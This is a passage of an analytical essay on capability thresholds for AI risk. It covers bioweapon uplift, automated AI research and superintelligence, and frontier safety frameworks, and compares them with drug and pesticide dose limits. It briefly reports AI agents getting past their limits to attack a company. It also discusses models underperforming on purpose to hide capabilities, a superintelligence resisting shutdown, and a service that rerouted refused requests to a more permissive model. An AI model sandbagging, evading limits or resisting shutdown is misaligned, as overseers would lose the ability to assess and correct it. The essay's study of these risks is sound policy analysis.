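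Newer trials with human participants are scarce. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial from November in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. It involved no laboratory work, and Reflection says the results are not statistically significant. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model, to find out what releasing Beam would add. This comparison is reasonable for assessing one release, but it can hide a trend across several. If ten successive releases each raise the chance of success by 10% relative to the release before, each increase looks minor, but the final chance is 2.6 times the original.

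### Barriers outside the model

People who doubt that AI has changed much stress that a biological weapon is a physical object. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. It tried repeatedly to make biological weapons and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. A chatbot would have given the cult better information, but that was only part of what it lacked.

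Obtaining materials is more likely to be a closed stage than learning the skill, since some of Hong's beginners managed to learn it. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences and check who is asking. If all of them did this perfectly, that route would be closed whatever model the customer had used, including one with downloadable weights, but a single careless supplier would reopen it. Screening also has to catch orders that models design to evade it. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design such orders, the model met all the criteria for one of ten targets. Anthropic doubts that passing this test means a design would work.

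A physical barrier can also weaken over time. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation, automated DNA synthesis and AI design tools may turn physical problems into information problems. In an early example from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with programming, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. The leading models matched or beat human experts on the tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that agents and specialised biological software may together have capabilities that tests of either one alone would miss. The Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the Hong trial.

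The case for a threshold is therefore strongest where somebody maintains the barrier, and weaker where the only barrier is the difficulty of the work, because these tools make the work easier.

### Many users and one disaster

People who think that no level is safe argue from the number of users. If a billion people can use a model and one in a million of them tries to make a biological weapon, there will be 1,000 attempts. If each attempt has to pass five stages, with a 20% chance of passing each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 27%. With a 25% chance at each stage, it is 62%. These are many small chances of the kind described earlier, so a model that raises each one slightly can make it much more likely that someone succeeds.

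The number of attempts is the weakest part of this argument. Nobody knows how many people would try, and the historical record suggests very few. With ten attempts instead of 1,000, the same improvement raises the risk from about 0.3% to 1%. The risk still triples, and 1% is high for a disaster on this scale, but it is far below 62%.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biology filters did not cover its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. If one person in a million were a would-be attacker, the chance that the group included at least one would be about 5%. The number of people matters more than the number of exchanges, since almost all of them could ask questions for years without wanting to hurt anyone.

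Attackers also differ in how close they are to success. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a government laboratory, who already had the skill and the materials. Such a person needs little or no help. A group that lacks one skill might need a little, and a beginner would need a great deal. As with other thresholds that vary between individuals, a small increase in help matters first to those who are nearly there, and the trials of novices did not include such people.

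The remaining argument is that nobody can manage this risk the way doctors manage lithium, by reacting to early signs. A contagious weapon might give no warning before the first success, and nobody could then take back the disease or the knowledge of how to make it. A closed stage would still make small amounts of help harmless, so this argument doesn't prove that they are dangerous, but it means that a mistake about whether the stage is closed would be extremely harmful.

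### General biology help and weapons help

So far "help" has meant both general help with biology and specific help with making or using a weapon, which people have good reason to treat differently. Only the general kind has an accepted use. It includes explaining research, planning experiments and analysing data, and the same work produces medicines and vaccines.

The general kind of help has substantial benefits. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex tasks and could assist researchers who are developing treatments. In a test of Mythos 5.1, the company gave five teams 16 hours to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the teams with specialists in plant disease from those with general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been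 impossible without the model. This ability to make up for missing specialists is good for farmers, but it could also help an attacker who lacks that expertise.

Setting an acceptable level of general help would require weighing its benefits against the added risk of an attack. Suppose the help saves 1,000 lives a year through better medicines but adds a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, so the help saves more lives than it is expected to take. If the added chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, which exceeds the number saved. None of the trials provides enough evidence to distinguish between these two cases. Some people would reject the help even in the first case, because they think avoiding a catastrophe matters more than reducing the average number of deaths.

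Specific help with biological weapons has no benefit to weigh against its harm. Even if a closed stage made a small amount of it harmless, nobody would have a reason to allow that amount. Such help belongs in the same row of the earlier table as cyanide and lead.

The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, makes a similar distinction. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a small stock. It bans weapons and equipment for delivering those germs and toxins whatever the quantity.

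The distinction is harder to apply to an AI model because a request may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five worrying cases. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, suggests more than Anthropic asserts, and in some of the cases the filters let the work through. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos models.

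In the first case, a service that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude. When its developers found that Claude refused sensitive requests, they sent those requests to another company's more permissive model. The fourth and fifth cases involved toxin research with largely medical aims. The filters mostly allowed this work by design, since the same research may produce both a compound that blocks pain and one that paralyses. Anthropic also cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of staff believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A user's honest account of the purpose would not have been enough to rule out weapons work there.

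The second and third cases come close to comparing dose with potency. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about altering a dangerous virus. The filters had confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In the other case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. A limit on the number of messages would have stopped the first user but not the second.

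Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it trusts. It has withheld the names and countries, so outsiders can't check its account, and it runs the kind of access programme it recommends. But its reasoning fits the cases. When the amount of help is such a poor guide to the danger, a supplier has to look at who is asking and what they are working on, as a pharmacist does with a prescription for fentanyl.

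## Automated AI research and superintelligence

AI research harms nobody directly, so the danger of automating it comes from what it could produce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Such a loop can have a tipping point beyond which it sustains or speeds itself up, so a real threshold is more plausible here than for cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

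### The tipping point

Suppose one unit of research progress improves AI models enough to produce r further units, which produce r² more, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

| r | Total progress from one unit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The threshold is exactly r = 1, but there is very little safe margin below it. Raising r from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the total only from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20. Someone who measured r as 0.9, give or take 0.1, would know only that the total was at least 5 and possibly unlimited.

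This tipping point marks where the process sustains itself, which may not be where harm begins, so it is not a threshold dose. At r = 0.99, the process would never run away, but its hundred units of progress could still produce a very dangerous model. Crossing the tipping point need not be a disaster either. Engineers use the same formula for neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and in steady operation they hold the equivalent of r at exactly 1. They can do this because some neutrons arrive seconds late, which leaves time to adjust the control rods. In AI research, r = 1 would mean each round produced as much progress as the last. At r = 1.1, ten rounds would produce about 16 units, which is much more alarming if a round takes a month than if it takes a year.

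The formula also treats r as constant, which is surely wrong, because r should fall as researchers use up the easy discoveries and rise as AI models take over more of the work.

Computing power may be a tighter limit. Researchers have to test their ideas, and ten times as many AI researchers can't run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. If a project needs 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for experiments, thinking ten times as fast cuts it from 100 days to 55, and even infinitely fast thinking would cut it only to 50. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts this in terms of σ, a measure of how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can raise the research effort only up to a ceiling. Progress could then run away only if the returns to research were so high that human researchers could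 have started a runaway without AI.

Eth and Davidson (2025) add, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, that training a new model from scratch takes months, but they think both limits can be worked around and that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson guesses that such a loop has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, but only a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. That would be a large but limited burst, as one would expect if r started above 1 and then fell.

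All of these estimates rest on weak data, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from how much research it produces per unit of computing on those tasks (efficiency). Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the paper's simulations, so it is the more likely bottleneck. But the paper notes that there is no agreed measure of research automation, and that it is unclear what data would measure the loop.

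### Measuring the speed of progress

Since nobody can measure r directly, companies and evaluators look at how fast models are improving. Anterola and colleagues propose that the trigger for all developers be progress of at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The score of Anthropic's best model rose 16 points in the 134 days before Claude Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. That was 2.66 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, well below the trigger.

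The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. Anterola and colleagues show that the two can be equivalent, since three months at five times the normal speed and one year at double speed both produce an extra year of progress. But this holds only for those periods. A developer that worked at double speed for ten years would gain ten extra years of progress and never reach the proposed trigger.

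The researchers sensibly insist on a fixed baseline. If the trend line were updated with each new model, steady acceleration would raise the line and become hard to see. The CDC's reference value for lead shifts in a similar way, because it is based on children's blood lead levels. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure is backward-looking, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help with it.

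Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for this delay. The company considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of progress at the old rate.

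The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and studying internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. But the models could not yet independently make highly significant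 contributions to the most important parts of training.

If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, it was responsible for about 0.7 of every 1.9 units of progress, which would make r about 0.4. This estimate doesn't show that r is safely below 1, because the newest models have barely begun to contribute and r may rise with each generation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check the reasoning behind this finding.

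Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the doubling implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. She estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour has to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for discoveries getting harder, she puts the growth in labour at roughly tenfold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the gains could soon compound extremely fast. Her calculation also gives a reason to doubt this, since roughly ten times the labour has only doubled progress.

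She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Tests may not provide better evidence, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

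### A limit recognised from a forecast

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic had not observed the doubling in its current models. A document published the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

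Doctors routinely act on forecasts. After a doctor raises a lithium dose, the blood level keeps climbing for about five days, so it would be foolish to wait for a tremor before acting. Anthropic has a similar reason to look ahead. It warned in its October filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

The doctor, however, can base the forecast on thousands of earlier patients and soon check it with a blood test, while Anthropic has no earlier cases to draw on. The company didn't state in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted forecasts that METR had seen. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic expects to pass the limit but can't judge whether that expectation is justified.

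Even a perfect forecast would not make this threshold a maximum dose, because nobody derived the factor of two from a measured tipping point or from harm to anyone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

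A patient who reaches the maximum dose of a drug stops taking it. Anthropic's plan at its threshold is to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development, test its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the findings. These may be the right things to do, but the research continues, so the threshold works as an action level rather than a maximum dose.

### Whether any superintelligence would be safe

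Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than every human at nearly every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Their claim is about potency, since they argue that a single superintelligence would be enough to do this, whoever built it and whatever they wanted it for.

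Their argument begins with the way developers make AI models, which is to adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training. Developers can't reliably read a model's aims from those numbers or set the aims they want. Few researchers would dispute this. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety need not depend on being able to do either. In their view, people who don't trust a system's aims can still restrict its access, monitor it and keep important decisions for themselves.

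Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the AI's aims will almost certainly be wrong. Evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. In the same way, an AI could do well in training and later pursue a goal that its trainers never intended and that leaves no room for people. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a 2025 review that developers can inspect their systems and test them in situations chosen to expose faults, which evolution could not do. He also doubted that imperfect aims would necessarily be catastrophic. The claim about aims seems to me the weakest part of their argument in the book, though nobody has shown that such tests work on a system cleverer than the testers.

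A superintelligence with almost any large aim would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, and think people can withhold power from an intelligent system. The AI agents that attacked an outside company in July 2026 complicate both views. They got past their limits though they were far from superintelligent, but people found out and could respond.

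The argument that no amount is safe rests on the premise that there would be no second try. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to study human extinction. Methods developed on weaker models would have to work the first time on a model strong enough to defeat everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such moment, because they think people and institutions change slowly and AI will spread through the economy over decades, with many failures small enough to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradual progress only makes the moment harder to see. In their view, some model will still be the first that could defeat everyone, and it may behave well until then.

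METR's estimate weakens the case for slow progress inside an AI company, which can use its own models without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. The estimate is much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, since it covers only well-specified tasks. In a 2025 article with forecasters from the AI Futures Project, who expect faster progress, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should look out for one.

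Someone who gave each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the risk at 41%. At 50% each, the risk would still be 6%, far more than any regulator would accept from a power station. The case for caution therefore holds even if Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident. To bring the risk down to an acceptable level, a critic needs strong evidence against at least one premise, not just general doubt about all four.

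### Computing limits in a proposed ban

Even Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there is a capability threshold for danger, since they did not expect the chatbots of 2025 to kill everyone. They argue that nobody knows where it is. Inspectors can't look for the threshold directly, but they can count chips and estimate how much computation a training run uses.

The book suggests that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A draft treaty that the same institute published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the chip limit would make it hard to secretly exceed the training limit. Like the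 British limit on packets of paracetamol, the chip limit restricts how much people have on hand and does not mark the point where harm begins.

The training limit is also far below anything known to be catastrophic. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the proposed maximum. This safety margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a legal training run would produce a better model than GPT-4 within three years. The draft treaty therefore restricts research into more efficient algorithms and allows officials to lower the limits.

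## What capability thresholds take for granted

The draft treaty would limit computation because inspectors can count it. Companies and governments have mostly adopted capability thresholds instead. A developer can fully comply with a capability threshold and still cause unacceptable harm, because the threshold depends on possibly false assumptions about weaker models, testing and other developers.

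### The thresholds in force

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company could choose its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published policies of this kind, and Anterola and colleagues report that nine of the 12 include capability thresholds.

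| Developer | Version | Thresholds | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems in sensitive roles; automated research | Company plans for each threshold, with separate recommendations for the industry |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
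| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Critical levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas | Assessment and mitigation, which can begin at the tracked level |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind's more recent tracked levels prompt a response when a risk is significant but has not yet reached the critical level, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

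Anthropic has changed its approach the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

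The frameworks differ most on cyber-attacks. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm would follow, so the same model could cross one company's line and not the other's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It said in an earlier version of its framework that it had not yet worked out where the line should be, and it dropped the category in February. It still puts strong cyber safeguards on Fable, but it has made no promise that outsiders could hold it to.

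The laws mostly rely on frameworks like these. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, that requires a safety framework with measurable risk tiers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, with similar requirements, takes effect in January 2027. Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but they let developers choose the capability thresholds.

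California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. That gives a cautious lawyer some reason to keep the framework vague.

### From computing power to risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare thresholds based on computing power, capabilities and risk. A computing threshold is easy to apply, even before training starts, but computing power is a very imperfect guide to risk, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. Capabilities are a better guide, and they would have a capability threshold trigger the safeguards. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It is the best in principle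 but the hardest to use, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

A threshold based on training compute can only be a first filter. The biological design model ESM3 was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, yet its specialised abilities may be more useful to someone making a weapon than those of a much larger chatbot.

Koessler and colleagues recommend starting from the risk and working back to the capability. Suppose a government decides to allow AI to add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack, and it expects 20 serious attempts a year. A model could then be allowed to raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one in 200,000, and the capability threshold should be set where models start to exceed that. If safeguards keep nine in ten attackers from using the model, it could raise the chance of success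 for each of the remaining two by up to ten times as much for the same total risk.

No trial of a few hundred volunteers could measure a change of one in 200,000, or even one in 20,000. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds when setting capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warn that a strict limit on estimated risk would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

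The example also shows that a capability threshold leaves a lot unstated. Where it should be set depends on how many attackers there are, how good the safeguards are and how much risk people will accept, none of which is a property of the model.

### The risk below the line

If a framework requires nothing extra of a model below the threshold, its developer is treating that model's risk as acceptable. The objection is that hardly anyone has said how much risk would be acceptable.

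Regulators in other industries put numbers on the risk they accept. American aviation guidance sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. At that rate, a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would have one such failure every ten years. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These numbers are much easier to argue with than a word like "severe". All twelve AI companies in Stelling and colleagues' assessment scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

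Defenders of thresholds can reply that a capability threshold may only mark the level at which to act, like the reference value for lead in children's blood.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework. It released the model two days later, having decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The Critical level is therefore not equivalent to a maximum dose, because OpenAI can still release a model that reaches it if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

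But if a threshold only prompts action, a test result below it is no evidence that a model's risk is acceptable. Anthropic comes closest to admitting this. Its policy requires regular reports on the risk that remains after safeguards, and the company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. Google DeepMind's tracked levels help by starting the response earlier, but a tracked level is also an action level, so whether the models below it pose an acceptable risk is still an open question.

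### TGN1412

A threshold is useful only if tests show that a model has crossed it, and show this before the model does harm. In a well-known case from drug testing, careful tests gave no warning.

In March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate certain immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose. Within about 90 minutes all six had a violent immune reaction, and their organs then began to fail. All survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

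The company's safety margin was much wider than the usual hundredfold, but it wrongly assumed that monkeys and people respond to the antibody in the same way. Researchers later found that the human immune cells behind the reaction carry the molecule TGN1412 attaches to, while the equivalent monkey cells lack it. So the monkeys could not have shown the danger at any dose. Staff had also injected the men only about ten minutes apart, which left little time to see how the first man reacted.

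The antibody seems to have a tolerable dose. In a later trial in Russia, doctors started at a thousandth of the London dose and raised it slowly, without another such reaction. An expert group that investigated the London trial had recommended a similar approach for risky new drugs, starting from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people instead of the largest that seems harmless in animals.

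A company that tests a model before release has a comparable problem, since users may later find better tools or instructions. Stelling and colleagues note that an AI system might also conceal a dangerous capability by doing badly on purpose. Toxicologists don't have this difficulty, because a monkey cannot fake good health.

Anthropic has been open about the limits of its tests. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not determined whether the model had reached its threshold for help with weapons, and it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out. In its current policy, the company acknowledges that it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. According to the policy's change log, the threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize".

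These admissions suggest a reply to the objection. A company doesn't need to detect the exact crossing if it acts as soon as it can no longer rule one out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, describes OpenAI doing this too. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it then paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules.

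Acting on doubt is sensible, but it would not have helped with TGN1412, because the test results were clear but wrong. It also matters when the doubt arises. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, but Astra was already in training and internal use when the company realised that it might be one. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of tasks were still on hold because their security was not yet good enough. Nobody has reported that Astra did any harm in the meantime, but it probably had the capability before it had all the safeguards it was meant to have, which a threshold should prevent.

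### Ten developers under the same limit

Suppose a regulator allows each developer to add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of some disaster. If ten developers each add half a point, all ten comply, but together they add about five points.

American pesticide law dealt with this problem in 1996. Until then, regulators had mostly judged each pesticide separately. The Food Quality Protection Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, water and the home, and to consider together all the pesticides that harm the body in the same way. Officials described the total allowance as a "risk cup" that these pesticides had to share, so a manufacturer could no longer argue that its own product added only a little. In 2006 the agency finished a joint assessment of about 30 organophosphates, which it grouped because they all block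 the same enzyme in the nervous system.

AI frameworks often allow roughly that argument. Companies make it in terms of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds when other models already exist. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework takes account of other developers' behaviour in this way. Anthropic's policy lets the company justify a decision partly on marginal grounds even when the risk from the whole industry is high. The company must then explain how its models compare with competitors', what the benefits are and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and an oversight trust must also approve the decision.

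There is a good case for looking at marginal risk. If an attacker can easily switch to a rival's model, a developer that withdraws its own gives up the model's benefits without preventing the attack.

But every developer can make this argument at once. Suppose the ten developers have equally capable models and any one of them is enough for an attacker. The danger is five points if at least one model is available and zero if none is. Each developer's marginal risk is zero, because withdrawing its model alone would change nothing. All ten would pass any limit on marginal risk, however strict, and the danger would still be five points. Stelling and colleagues make a related criticism, that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip across the whole industry.

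If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match them, and to delay if necessary. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has close rivals and some of them are careless, which is the situation it says it expects. In that case, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

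A single company can't solve this, because it controls only its own models. A regulator could do what the pesticide law does and set a single allowance to cover all the models that help with the same kind of attack. It would then have to divide the allowance among the developers, who would presumably fight over their shares.

### A line drawn for last year's prices

A capability threshold that is set correctly when a company adopts it may be wrong a year later, even if nobody has made a mistake.

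One reason is that newer models can do the same work for less money. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, typically solved the Zero Energy range at less than half GPT-6 Astra's cost.

Falling prices matter most just below the threshold, where no special safeguards apply. Suppose a model in this range can attempt a fraud for $10,000, and its developer accepts the risk because few criminals would pay that much. If costs fell tenfold a year, an attempt would cost $1,000 after one year and $100 after two. Later models might be no more capable than the first, so none would cross the threshold, but criminals could make many times more attempts. In the earlier example of the biological attack, if there were 200 attempts instead of 20, the threshold should allow only a tenth as much help per attempt.

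This reasoning depends on an assumed tenfold rate, which may apply only to computation, since a laboratory or a network of money launderers does not get much cheaper from year to year. Defences can also improve, which would justify raising the threshold. And a strict threshold for closed models protects people less once an open-weight model has the same ability, which may happen within months.

The usual reply is that companies can revise their thresholds, and they do. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in less than three years. By comparison, American regulators must review each pesticide at least every 15 years, which would be far too slow for AI.

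But when companies revise their thresholds often, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects a mistake or backs away from a commitment. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and survive on their own with a checkpoint that only called for further testing. It had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not require its stricter safeguards. That may well have been right, but Stelling and colleagues found other revisions across the industry that weakened commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic at least publishes a log of its changes with reasons.

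Frameworks would be easier to keep up to date if companies stated the assumptions behind them. If a company wrote that its threshold was based on 20 attempts a year at a certain price, anyone could see when that assumption was no longer true. I know of no company that has published a threshold in this form.

### Safety factors and safeguards

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually adds safeguards and releases it anyway, assuming that the safeguards will reduce the dose reaching dangerous users enough to offset the model's greater potency.

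In OpenAI's tests, Astra complied with about a fifth as many forbidden cyber requests as GPT-5.6 Sol did. If a successful request to Astra is more than five times as useful to an attacker, the improvement in refusals has not offset the increase in capability. It could easily be that useful, because Astra completed a practice attack that Sol never did. OpenAI also has other safeguards, including monitoring and limits on who can use the most advanced functions.

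Several layers of protection can be much better than one. If each of three layers misses a tenth of attacks, and the misses are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. But if the attacks that defeat one layer also defeat the others, one in ten gets through. An attacker will look for those attacks and can share a trick that works. When one person learns to defeat a model's filter, the filter becomes weaker more or less everywhere, unlike a tablet's coating when someone learns to dissolve it.

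Toxicologists deal with this sort of uncertainty by applying a safety factor. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration began the practice of dividing an animal no-effect level by 100 in the 1950s. Regulators may divide again if the study was short or important tests are missing, and the 1996 pesticide law added another factor of ten to protect children unless good data showed that they didn't need it. Because the limit is lower when less is known, a manufacturer that wants a higher one has a reason to pay for better studies.

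The closest thing to this in AI was a rule in Anthropic's first policy. The company planned to test its models each time their effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

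Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how a model's performance might improve. A toxicologist might find this reasoning odd, since uncertainty is the usual reason for a safety factor. But a fixed number can also give false comfort, as the safety factor of 500 did with TGN1412.

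The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin but does not specify its size. Companies that sign the code must allow for models improving after testing, tests failing to bring out a model's full ability, and people getting round the safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) takes a less formal approach and says that it applies safeguards before models reach its critical levels.

Numerical margins are harder to find for AI, partly because nobody knows what a hundredth of a capability would be. A margin would have to apply to something countable. For example, a company could test each model with ten times as many tokens as an attacker is likely to pay for, or treat a threshold as crossed at a 5% success rate instead of 50%. Even then, the margin might not last, because if costs fell tenfold a year, an attacker could afford the extra tokens after one year.

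### Critics and defenders

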